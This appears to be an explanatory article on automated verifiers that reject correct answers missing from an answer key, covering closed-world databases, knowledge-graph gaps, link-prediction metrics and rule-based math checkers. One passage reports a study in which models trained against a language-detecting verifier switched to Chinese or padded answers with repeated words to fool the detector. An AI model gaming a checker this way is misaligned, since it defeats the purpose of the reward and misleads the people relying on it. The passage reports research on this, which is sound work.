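# Automated Verifiers That Mark Correct but Unlisted Answers Wrong

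## What a closed-world verifier is and how it rejects correct answers

An automated verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct. It usually compares the answer with a reference, such as an answer key, a database, a set of documents or a set of tests. Researchers use verifiers to score AI models on benchmarks, and developers use them to train models, because a program can mark far more answers than people have time to read. Even a reference without errors can be incomplete. If it is, a verifier that rejects every answer it cannot match will reject some correct ones.

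Rare-disease diagnosis provides a simple example. In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave language models a patient's clinical findings and asked for up to ten candidate diagnoses. A fixed lexicon matched each disease name to an identifier from OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man, a catalogue of genetic diseases), and the list of possible diagnoses contained 8,553 diseases. If a patient has a disease that is not on the list and a model correctly names it as its first choice, the lexicon finds no identifier, the name is dropped from the model's ranking, and the case is scored as an error, just as if the model had made the disease up. Jiang and colleagues kept such patients out of their test by scoring only cases whose confirmed disease was on the list, but a hospital cannot limit its patients to those with listed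 diseases.

### Closed and open worlds

The rule behind that rejection comes from database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), Raymond Reiter called it the closed-world assumption, which treats as false whatever the database does not contain or imply. He wanted such a rule because false statements about any subject vastly outnumber true ones. An airline, for example, would store only the pairs of cities that each flight connects, not all the pairs it doesn't. If a search finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the user concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

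The closed-world assumption adds the negation of every simple statement that does not follow from a database. For example, if "flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse" does not follow from the database, the assumption adds that flight 103 does not connect them. The closed-world answers to a query are whatever follows from the database together with all the added negations. The open-world assumption adds no negations, so a statement that the database neither proves nor refutes stays unknown.

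Reiter shows the difference with a table of four teachers, three students and four recorded teacher-student pairs. Teachers a and b both teach student B. If we ask who does not teach B, the open-world reading gives no names, because nothing in the table rules out that c and d teach B as well. The closed-world reading gives c and d, as most people would expect. But Reiter noted that the closed-world convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", a condition he thought most applications met.

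A railway timetable satisfies the closed-world assumption that anything unlisted is false, because the operator decides which trains run and writes them down. A list of a person's children in a biographical database does not, because somebody compiled it from articles and obituaries, and a missing name may mean either that there was no such child or that nobody recorded one. Looking up a missing entry gives the same empty result in both lists, but what that result means depends on how the list was made.

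*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains why biographical lists have gaps. The sources are incomplete, and some exist only on paper or on web pages that nothing links to. Software that extracts facts from text misses many of them, and the best systems found only 75% of the facts in one popular test collection. Human editors run out of time. Most methods for measuring the gaps come from work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of subject, relation and object.

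A missing entry can't be detected from the list alone. Reiter found that the closed-world assumption can lead to contradictions. If a database holds only "P is true of a or of b", neither "P is true of a" nor "P is true of b" follows from it, so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the original statement. He also proved that this never happens in a large class of databases that includes plain lists of positive facts. A list with one child missing therefore stays consistent when a verifier reads it as complete, and only someone with outside information will notice the error.

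The open-world assumption avoids these errors, but as Razniewski and colleagues point out, it makes it impossible to answer "no" to any query on a database of positive facts. A verifier that followed it strictly could accept an answer or abstain, but never reject one. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* gives an odd example in which a number is known not to be a man's telephone number, yet under the open-world assumption the question remains unsettled.

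Computer scientists therefore developed local versions of the closed-world assumption, which assume completeness only for some relations or parts of the data. Golden, Etzioni and Weld, in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (1994), built one into a planner for a software agent that worked in Unix. An agent that has just listed a directory can treat it as closed, because any file missing from the listing is not in the directory, but it cannot rule out files in directories it has not listed. This kept the agent from looking for information it already had and substantially improved its performance.

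For databases of facts, a popular local rule is the partial completeness assumption. If the database records at least one value for a given subject and relation, the rule treats the list of values as complete. If it records none, the rule treats the values as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues report that the rule often holds, but their running example, a small record about Marie Curie, also shows where it fails. The record gives one birthplace, Warsaw, and a person has only one, so treating that list as complete is safe. It gives one citizenship, Polish, and omits the Russian and the French. It lists two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, and omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The rule would mark all three omitted facts false. Similarly, if a record named only her daughter Irène, the rule would mark Ève as a wrong answer.

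### From databases to verifiers

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a question and a model's output and returns a reward of 0 or 1. It also defines an ideal verifier, which is always right but which nobody can build or afford for most tasks. A false negative is a correct answer that the real verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts.

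*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) specifies the verifier function for tasks with an answer key: it returns 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. This builds in the closed-world assumption, because the function returns 0 both for wrong answers and for correct answers that are missing from the key.

*VeriLogic* (2026) takes a different approach. It trains models on logic problems whose answer may be True, False or Unknown. The model tries separately to prove the statement and its negation, and a checker tests each proof. A successful proof earns a verification reward. If both proofs fail, the system does not treat this as evidence that Unknown is correct, and it gives no verification reward for that answer.

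Some accounts of verifiers leave out false rejections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends database lookup for checking factual answers, unit tests for code and proof checkers for logic, but the only failure it names for such training is that a model finds wrong answers that pass. Database lookup is the same kind of check as an answer key. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that checkers which match answers by rule fail mostly by rejecting correct ones. Tests for program code more often let wrong programs through, and language models acting as judges also tend to err towards accepting answers.

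### Form mismatch and missing answer

A closed-world verifier rejects correct answers for two reasons. The first is a form mismatch, where the model gives the listed answer but writes it differently. For example, the list has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", or the list has an interval and the model writes an inequality. The second is a missing answer, which is correct but isn't on the list in any form, such as the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that the record about Curie omits.

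In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, two clinical experts reviewed 400 cases in which the lexicon had failed to match a model's output, 100 from each of four models. Their categories included form mismatches, where the lexicon should have recognised the name of a listed disease, and real diseases that OMIM does not contain. In a random sample of 190 unmatched names, the experts classed 22% to 23% as form mismatches and about half as invalid or invented. Repairing the lexicon with their corrections did not change the verdict on any first-choice diagnosis, since a real disease can still be the wrong diagnosis for the patient.

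Form mismatches are errors in the comparison, so a better comparison fixes them without any change to the reference. When a correct answer is missing from the reference, someone has to extend the reference or find a way to check the answer without it.

The difference matters even more to a model in training, because the model can avoid a form mismatch by rewriting its answer. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums with decimals, using a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English, which at the start meant nearly all correct answers. The Qwen model switched to Chinese. OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

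Rewording a correct answer doesn't help if the key omits it. If the question is "Which Nobel Prize did Marie Curie win?" and the key lists only Physics, "Chemistry" scores 0 in any language or notation. The model can earn the reward only by answering "Physics", which is also true, so at worst its answers become less varied. For the patient with the unlisted disease, no true answer scores, and if the key records the nearest listed disease instead, the model is rewarded for a misdiagnosis.

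Some answers that seem to differ from the record only in wording are actually broader or narrower diagnoses. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a grader that accepts the parent category of the recorded disease, such as "cryoglobulinemic vasculitis" when the record has "mixed cryoglobulinemia type II". In Reiter's terms this is sound, since the broader diagnosis follows from the narrower one. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a scoring scheme that gives 0 to any answer more specific than the recorded diagnosis. If the patient does have the subtype that the model named, the model scores 0 for a correct answer that the record neither contains nor implies.

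### What a rejection does in training

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term. Earlier methods scored a model's responses with a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that second model with a verification function. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

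The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto choice for RLVR. It dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and needs no outside estimate of how good an answer ought to be, because it compares answers to the same question with one another. For each question the policy produces a group of answers (64 in the original work). Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, which in RLVR is 0 or 1, and from the rewards the algorithm computes an advantage:

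Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so when an answer is rejected, the reasoning that led to it also becomes less likely.

Suppose a group of eight answers has four that are correct and listed, two that are correct but missing from the reference, and two that are wrong. The verifier gives four 1s and four 0s, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. After normalization, the four listed answers get +1 and the other four get −1, so the two unlisted correct answers are penalized as much as the two wrong ones. An ideal verifier would have given six 1s, and each correct answer would have received about +0.58.

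The penalty for a rejected answer depends on how many of the other answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts seven answers out of eight, the rejected answer gets −2.65. If it accepts only one, each of the seven rejected answers gets −0.38. A false negative is therefore penalized most on questions where the verifier accepts most of the policy's answers. Part of the penalty's size comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and Gupta and Joshi note a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops this division. The two penalties are then −0.88 and −0.13, which are still far apart.

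If the reference omits every correct answer that the policy can find, the verifier rejects the whole group. Every reward then equals the mean, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The effect of false negatives over a full training run is clearest in mathematics, where researchers have compared runs with and without them.

### How many rejected answers are correct

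The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. It can differ greatly from the share of rejected answers that are correct, which is what someone reviewing the rejections wants to know.

Let p be the share of all answers that are correct, and f the false-negative rate. Assume that the verifier accepts no wrong answers. Rejected answers then come from two sources: the correct ones that the verifier turns down, which make up pf of all answers, and the wrong ones, which make up 1 − p. Together they come to pf + 1 − p, or 1 − p(1 − f). The share of rejections that are correct is therefore

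pf / (1 − p(1 − f))

The table applies this to 1,000 answers.

| Correct answers (p) | False-negative rate (f) | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 25 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 98% | 5% | 49 | 20 | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 500 | 33% |

The verifier is equally good in the first three rows; only the answerer improves. The number of correct answers among the rejections barely doubles, but their share rises because there are far fewer wrong answers. With f at 5%, most rejections are mistakes by the verifier once the answerer is right more than about 95% of the time. In the last row, the reference misses half of a mediocre answerer's correct answers, yet two thirds of the rejections are still right. Absence from a nearly complete list is therefore good evidence that a weak answerer is wrong,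 but it becomes poor evidence as the answerer improves.

The assumption that a verifier accepts no wrong answers is nearly true for some verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. If a verifier does accept some wrong answers, it rejects fewer of them, so correct answers make up a larger share of its rejections than the formula gives.

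The coverage of a reference, which is the share of all correct answers that it contains, determines f only if the answerer is equally likely to give any correct answer. Razniewski and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that Marie Curie received 37 awards, so the two in their record give a coverage of 5.4%. A model asked to name one of her awards will most likely say the Nobel Prize in Physics, which is on the list, so f may be small despite the low coverage. With the same list, f is much higher for a model that was trained on a wider range of text and names awards few people remember.

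Papers do not always distinguish between the two shares. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based verifier had rejected, and found that 38.5% of them were correct. Their abstract describes this as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejections. Calculating f from this figure also requires knowing how often the model was right. The verifier rejected 63% of the model's correct answers if the model was right half the time, but only 7% if it was right 90% of the time.

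## Knowledge graphs: estimating how many true facts are missing

An often-cited measure of missing facts comes from Freebase, a collaborative knowledge graph that Google has since closed. *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering* (West, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) found that 71% of the roughly 3 million people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth. Everyone has a birthplace, and Freebase's schema made it mandatory, as *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) points out. The facts that Freebase did contain had an estimated accuracy of 99%.

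West and colleagues counted missing values for nine relations, both for everyone in Freebase and for the 100,000 people users searched for most often. The table shows the share of people with a recorded value, calculated from those counts.

| Relation | Value recorded, 100,000 most searched-for | Value recorded, all 3 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 87% | 29% |
| Nationality | 79% | 25% |
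| Profession | 76% | 32% |
| Education | 37% | 9% |
| Spouses | 32% | 8% |
| Parents | 23% | 6% |
| Children | 20% | 6% |
| Siblings | 17% | 4% |
| Ethnicity | 14% | 1% |

A blank under spouses or children is often correct, because many people have none. Everyone has parents, but Freebase listed none for 94% of the people in it. Freebase was far more likely to list a birthplace for famous people, though fame had much less effect on whether it listed their relatives.

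Wikidata, the volunteer-edited knowledge graph that serves Wikipedia and its sister projects, has similar gaps today. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed records of 6.5 million people downloaded on 6 August 2026. About 64% had no birthplace listed, 62% no citizenship and 99% no ethnicity. The two birthplace figures come from different databases covering different people, so they don't show a trend.

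Coverage also varies by place and language. Western European and North American countries account for about 53% of the citizenship statements but only 14% of the world's population. Among the birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with a worldwide baseline of 27.4%. Every person had a label in English, but 18% had one in Hindi and 5% in Swahili. A verifier that matches names could therefore reject a correct Hindi answer even when Wikidata contains the fact, which would be a form mismatch.

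Some of this unevenness comes from the sources available to editors. Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) give this caveat in *SQuIREL* about their own comparison of oil paintings, in which 48% of the Brazilian paintings and none of the French ones had thin entries. Editors' interests matter too. In *Filling in the Blanks?*, Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers on Wikidata's gaps and note that most editors keep to a small number of subjects.

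For some relations, whether a fact is missing seems to depend on the fact itself. Only 0.23% of the people in Kronk's data had a stated sexual orientation. About three quarters of those were listed as something other than heterosexual, compared with about 12% of people in the surveys Kronk used. People tend to mention an orientation when it differs from the majority's. The most common true answer is therefore the one most often missing, and a closed-world verifier would reject "heterosexual" for nearly everyone.

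### Estimating completeness without knowing the truth

Counting blank fields works for birthplaces, since everyone has exactly one, but not for awards or children, whose number varies from person to person. It also misses people and places that have no entry at all. Researchers need an estimate of the true total to measure coverage in these cases.

Sometimes there is no true total to measure coverage against until someone decides which facts to include. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should count.

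The most direct method is to compare the graph with a trusted list. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) did this for 4,325 parliamentary speakers. Wikidata had a date of birth, party and offices for about 98% to 100% of them, but a place of education for only about 24%. Identifiers from library catalogues were also very common in these entries, which suggests that editors work from them. If so, high coverage of members of parliament is weak evidence of high coverage of people whom no institution catalogues.

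In *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019), Luggen, Difallah and colleagues compared Wikidata with outside totals for eight classes. Wikidata had 6,256 of the 6,258 municipalities in the Czech Republic and 848 of 864 paintings by Vincent van Gogh, but only 63 of 93 cathedrals in Mexico. It had 444,222 mountains, against an outside count of about a million that Luggen and colleagues regard as rough. Such totals exist for few classes, mostly ones that someone has already counted.

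Text can give the total for a single person. If a biography says that Marie Curie had two daughters and the graph names only one, the graph is missing the other. Software that looks for such totals must recognise that a "trilogy" means three books, and that "three books and 20 articles" makes 23 publications. Razniewski and colleagues describe a system with 30 hand-written patterns for finding numbers of children, which were right more than 90% of the time. It found the number of children for 86,200 people in Wikidata, and Wikidata listed all the children for only 2.65% of them. That percentage covers only people whose number of children was stated in text, and it may not hold for others.

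Researchers can also learn rules that predict which lists are complete. Possible clues are that the list has at least one value (the partial completeness assumption treats this alone as enough), that it has stopped growing between editions of the graph, or that the person has a long Wikipedia article. Human checkers establish which lists are complete for a sample of people. A program then searches for rules that fit the sample, such as "popular people have complete lists of awards", and applies them to everyone else. Razniewski and colleagues report that this worked well for nine of ten relations, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90% to 100%. The exception was spouses, because it was still hard to predict whether the graph had omitted another marriage.

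Another method looks for properties that every member of a class must have. If the share of members with a recorded property stays constant across subclasses, the method treats the property as obligatory and every blank as a missing fact. The share of women with a recorded spouse changes when one looks only at royal consorts, so the method doesn't treat marriage as obligatory for women. At one setting, 80% of the properties it labeled obligatory truly were, but it found only 40% of all obligatory properties. The method assumes that the graph samples facts evenly. In Freebase, 29% of all people had a recorded birthplace, compared with 87% of the most searched-for people, though everyone has a birthplace. A subclass made up mostly of famous people could therefore make birthplace look optional.

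### Capture-recapture and the items that lists rarely catch

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a pond by marking some, releasing them and checking what fraction of the next catch is marked. The same calculation works for two lists that different people compiled.

Suppose that one list has 600 items, another has 500, and 300 items appear on both. The first list contains 300 of the 500 items on the second, or 60%. If the second list is a fair sample of everything, the first also contains 60% of everything, so the total is 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. In general,

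estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number of items on both

The two lists together hold 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 items, so their combined coverage is 80%, and an estimated 200 items are on neither.

*drpop* (2021) explains that the total cannot be worked out from just two lists without some assumption about how they relate. The usual assumption is independence, which means that an item's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other. Independence fails when some items are easier to find than others, even if the two compilers work separately. Suppose there are 500 common items and 500 rare ones, and each list has a 90% chance of including any common item and a 10% chance of including any rare one. The table gives the average results.

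| | Common items | Rare items | All items together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| On each list | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| On both lists | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| On at least one list | 495 | 95 | 590 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 500 | 500 | 610 |

For all items together, the estimate is 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610. The lists jointly hold 590 items, which is 59% of the true total but 97% of the estimated total. The estimate implies that about 20 items are missing, but 410 are, and 405 of the missing items are rare.

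The error arises because an item on the first list is probably a common one, so it has an 82% chance of being on the second list too, compared with 50% for an item picked at random. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same effect in health surveys, where differences between people make the lists positively dependent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states that positive dependence makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high, and recommends using at least three sources.

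If the analyst knows which items are common and which are rare, estimating each group separately removes the bias, as the last row of the table shows. But the estimate for the rare group depends on only five shared items. Chance could have made that number two, which would give an estimate of 1,250, or eight, which would give 313. Separating the groups also requires knowing what makes an item hard to find, and often nobody does.

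More lists help only with items that have a reasonable chance of turning up. If there were another 10,000 items, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being on a given list, each list would grow by one item on average and the overlap would hardly change, but the true total would rise from 1,000 to 11,000. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show that, in general, very different unseen populations can fit the same lists equally well. If the items' chances of being on at least one list are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the natural estimator has an infinite expected squared error, even if the analyst knows the chance for every item that turned up.

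Johndrow and colleagues therefore suggest estimating only the number of items whose chance of being on at least one list exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the target in the example becomes the 500 common items, of which the lists contain 495. This estimate is much more reliable, but it leaves out the rare answers, which a strong model is more likely to give than a weak one.

Luggen and colleagues adapted capture-recapture to a single graph by using its edit history in place of separate lists. They divided Wikidata's history into months and counted one observation whenever an edit mentioned an item during a month. Items with only one observation suggest that others have had none. The simplest version is the Good-Turing estimate:

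estimated total = D / (1 − f₁/n)

Here D is the number of items already in the class, n is the number of observations, and f₁ is the number of items observed exactly once. If 2,000 observations cover 800 items, and 200 of those items were observed exactly once, the estimated class size is 800 / 0.9, or about 889. The method assumes that the class has a fixed size, that observations are independent and can repeat, and that each item's chance of being observed stays constant.

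Real classes violated these assumptions, making some estimates too low and others too high. In the last months of the data, the Good-Turing estimate for Mexican cathedrals was on average less than 2% above the number in Wikidata, although a third of the cathedrals were missing. Such an underestimate would be expected if editors kept returning to the same well-known cathedrals. For video game consoles, a more elaborate estimator gave about twice the number in Wikidata, which was more than the true total of 184. Bulk imports also caused overestimates, because they add many items at once that nobody has yet edited again.

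Luggen and colleagues suggest calling a class complete only if the estimated total is within about 0.1% of the current count. French communes passed this test, but waterfalls and Mexican cathedrals did not. That result was correct for the cathedrals, even though the estimate of their total was badly wrong.

### Grading predictions against an incomplete graph

Because knowledge graphs have so many gaps, researchers train models to predict the missing facts. To test a model, they hide a recorded fact, such as Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics, and ask the model which awards she won. The model scores every entity in the graph, and the researchers check where the hidden answer ranks. Its reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The average over all test questions is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. Another common measure, Hits@10, is the share of hidden answers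 that rank in the top ten.

A good model should also rank Curie's other awards highly, so the test first removes those that the graph records. This step, called filtering, doesn't remove correct answers that the graph omits, so the test treats them as false. Suppose the model's first three answers are awards that Curie won but the graph omits, and the hidden answer comes fourth. All four answers are right, but the reciprocal rank is 0.25 instead of 1, the same score as for a model that put three awards she never won first.

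According to *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026), the usual training method and the usual tests still treat any fact that is not in the graph as false. *On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) had already listed this among the flaws of the standard metrics.

Treating unrecorded triples as false does less harm in training than in testing. Nickel and colleagues calculate that Freebase's entities and relations allow more than 10¹⁹ possible triples, of which only a tiny fraction can be true. A false example drawn at random from the unrecorded triples is therefore almost certainly false. Testing looks at the top of the ranking, where a good model puts the triples most likely to be true, so an unrecorded triple there is more likely to be true than one drawn at random.

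In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) asked a model which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The two hidden answers, swimming and sailing, both ranked fifth after filtering, which gave an MRR of 20%. The four answers above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also correct but missing from the graph. When Yang and colleagues checked the model's first 30 answers by hand and added the six missing sports they found, the MRR rose to 82%.

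To find out how common this is, Zhou, Chen and colleagues took 1,023 test triples from FB15k-237, a popular test collection based on Freebase (*Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective*, 2022). They gathered the top ten predictions of six models for each question, which gave 21,469 new triples. They automatically rejected the obviously wrong ones, such as those with the wrong type of entity, and had graduate students look up the remaining 12,599. Two students judged each triple, and a third settled disagreements.

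The number of triples known to be true rose from 1,023 to 2,738, so the original test set contained only 37% of them. Still, only 8% of the newly labeled triples were true, so most predictions that the standard test counts as wrong were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues rescored 13 models with the new labels, their ranking changed drastically. Scores changed less when each question counted once, by its best-ranked correct answer, instead of once for every correct answer.

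### Why better models gain so little

Yang and colleagues worked out how missing answers affect MRR in general. They assumed that each question has N correct answers outside the training data, each missing from the test set with probability β. The model recognises each correct answer with probability ℓ, which they call the model's strength, and ranks the answers it recognises in random order. In the simplest case, whether the model recognises an answer is independent of whether that answer is missing from the test set.

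Suppose that the model recognises a hidden answer along with m true answers that are missing from the test set. The hidden answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1, so its average reciprocal rank is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m + 1)) / (m + 1)

The sum on top grows roughly like the logarithm of m, while the number it is divided by grows in proportion to m. A stronger model recognises more of the hidden answers, which raises its score, but it also recognises more of the missing ones, which push the hidden answers down. The two effects nearly cancel, and what remains is a logarithm:

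expected MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

When each question has 43 correct answers and 35% of them are missing from the knowledge graph, a model that recognises half of the answers gets a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of about 0.17, and a perfect model gets about 0.22. Doubling the share of answers a model recognises therefore raises its MRR by only about 0.05, and no model can get near the maximum of 1.

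Random variation can easily hide such small differences. In the same setting, Yang and colleagues calculate that, for a model that recognises about 70% of the answers, a test needs at least 1,140 questions to detect a five-percentage-point improvement in strength with a 5% risk of ranking the two models in the wrong order. Detecting a one-point improvement requires 28,500 questions.

More questions don't help if the missing facts are related to what a model can predict. For example, a graph's editors may have used one type of model to fill gaps. The facts still missing are then mostly ones that this type fails to predict, so it ranks fewer true but unlisted answers above the hidden ones. It can then get a higher MRR than a stronger model of another type.

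To test the theory, Yang and colleagues needed a graph with no missing facts, so they generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 entities and 192,532 facts and used a reasoning program to derive every relationship. They then deleted facts at random and compared 18 versions of four types of model on the full and reduced test sets. As a model improved on the full set, its score on the reduced set rose more and more slowly, and the effect was stronger when more facts were missing. With 75% of the facts left, some versions of one model scored higher than a rival on the full set but lower on the reduced one.

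A family tree has stricter rules than Freebase or Wikidata, and real models do not simply divide answers into recognised and unrecognised ones. The theory also applies only to questions with several correct answers. A person has only one birthplace, for example, so if that is the hidden answer, no other correct answer can outrank it.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking MRR against measures that depend less on the first few places. One such measure replaces 1/rank with 1/log₂(rank + 1), so the hidden answer in fourth place in the Curie example would score 0.43 instead of 0.25. On the family tree, such measures followed the models' true performance more closely than MRR did, but they still count missing answers as wrong. Correcting for those answers directly would require knowing how many there are, and *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) notes that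 this number is still unknown for real graphs.

### Leaving some predictions unscored

Another approach is to count a prediction as wrong only where there is reason to think the graph is complete. The partial completeness assumption is one such rule. In Freebase, it would have left predicted birthplaces unscored for the 71% of people who had none on record. But on the Olympics question, the graph lists swimming and sailing, so the rule incorrectly marks water polo wrong.

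In *Start from Zero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose assuming that if the graph records any relation between two entities, it records all of them. Any other predicted relation between the two then counts as false, unless it is similar to a recorded one, as "has parent" is to "has father". Two relations are similar if at least 80% of the pairs that have one of them also have the other. If the graph records no relation between two entities, a prediction about them counts as unknown.

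This rule would leave water polo unscored if the graph has no other link between water polo and the 1956 Games. But it wrongly rejects other correct predictions. Suppose a graph gives Paris as someone's birthplace but omits that she also died there. Many people die somewhere other than their birthplace, so the two relations are not similar, and the rule marks the prediction that she died in Paris as false.

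Zhang and colleagues' precision score is the average of two figures, one for the predictions that the rule can classify and one for all predictions, including the unknown ones. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, of which 20 are in the test set, 20 count as false and 60 are unknown. Its precision is 50% on the classified predictions and 20% on all of them, so its score is 35%. The second figure penalizes a model for making huge numbers of predictions that nobody can check, but a true prediction outside the test set still lowers the score.

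*A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* sets a stricter condition for rejection. It divides predictions into those that the graph and its rules prove, contradict, or leave open. If the rules allow only one birthplace and the graph records Warsaw for Curie, then Paris contradicts them. A fourth award for Curie contradicts nothing, so it stays open. Rejecting only contradicted predictions avoids rejecting true ones as long as the recorded facts and rules are correct, but it can reject hardly any predictions for relations such as awards.

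One test in *BLADE* (2026) avoids part of the problem by removing some true triples from the graph before training and then measuring how well the model picks them out from false ones. These triples are certainly true, but because somebody once recorded them, they may be easier to find than facts nobody has recorded.

Human checking, as Zhou and colleagues did it, requires no assumption about where the graph is complete, but it takes a lot of labor. Their 12,599 judgments covered only 5% of the FB15k-237 test set, so the whole set would take about 250,000, and a new model with different top answers would require further checks.

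## Mathematics training: correct answers rejected by the answer key

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so its key is much closer to complete than a list of Marie Curie's awards. But the same number can be written in many forms, and a checker will reject a correct answer in a form it does not recognise. Researchers have measured these mismatches in detail. They have also trained models with and without them, which shows how false rejections affect learning.

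### How a rule-based checker compares answers

The model is usually instructed to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical formulas. A rule-based checker extracts the boxed answer, normalises it (for instance, by removing spaces and dollar signs) and compares it with the reference. The simplest checkers compare the two character by character. Others also test whether two numbers agree within a small tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

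Any of these steps can fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key lists 1/3. Other cases depend on the question. "180 minutes" is the same answer as "3 hours", but a checker needs a rule about units to match them.

Xin (2026) tested four checker configurations on 4,990 reference answers in *Where the Verifier Fails*. Xin rewrote each answer in ways that cannot change its mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop, and had the checkers compare the rewrite with the original. Every rejection was therefore a mistake, and nobody had to judge the cases by hand. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same software library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of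 the rewrites.

Under Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, the checker would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. A few lines of code could fix much of this. Xin's percentages depend on the mix of rewrites, so they do not measure how often the checkers would reject a real model's answers. But they do mean that two laboratories could report different scores for the same answers if their checkers had different settings.

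Loosening the comparison can let wrong answers through. One of Xin's four checkers treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Xu and colleagues audited a real model's answers and found that 87,000 of the 226,000 rejections (38.5%) were mistakes. They had two language models re-examine every rejected answer and counted it as correct only if both judged it correct. When they hand-checked 200 of the answers both models had accepted, 199 were correct.

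The audit's design also allows a rough estimate of the false-negative rate. The model gave four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, about a million in total, so the checker accepted at most about 774,000. Adding the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers gives at most 861,000 correct ones, of which the checker rejected at least 10%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar figure for another test set, MATH-500, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

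Most of the false rejections involved an answer or reference containing ordinary words. The next most common involved formatting and notation. The rate varied a lot by problem source, and in a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label whether each one matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from their strongest model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on the hardest of the four sets. With a false-negative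 rate of 14%, more than half of all rejections are mistakes when the model answers 90% of problems correctly.

The checkers also rejected a larger fraction of correct answers as the models got better. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are more complicated to compare. As models improve, a rejection is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because the models give fewer wrong answers and the checker rejects more of the correct ones.

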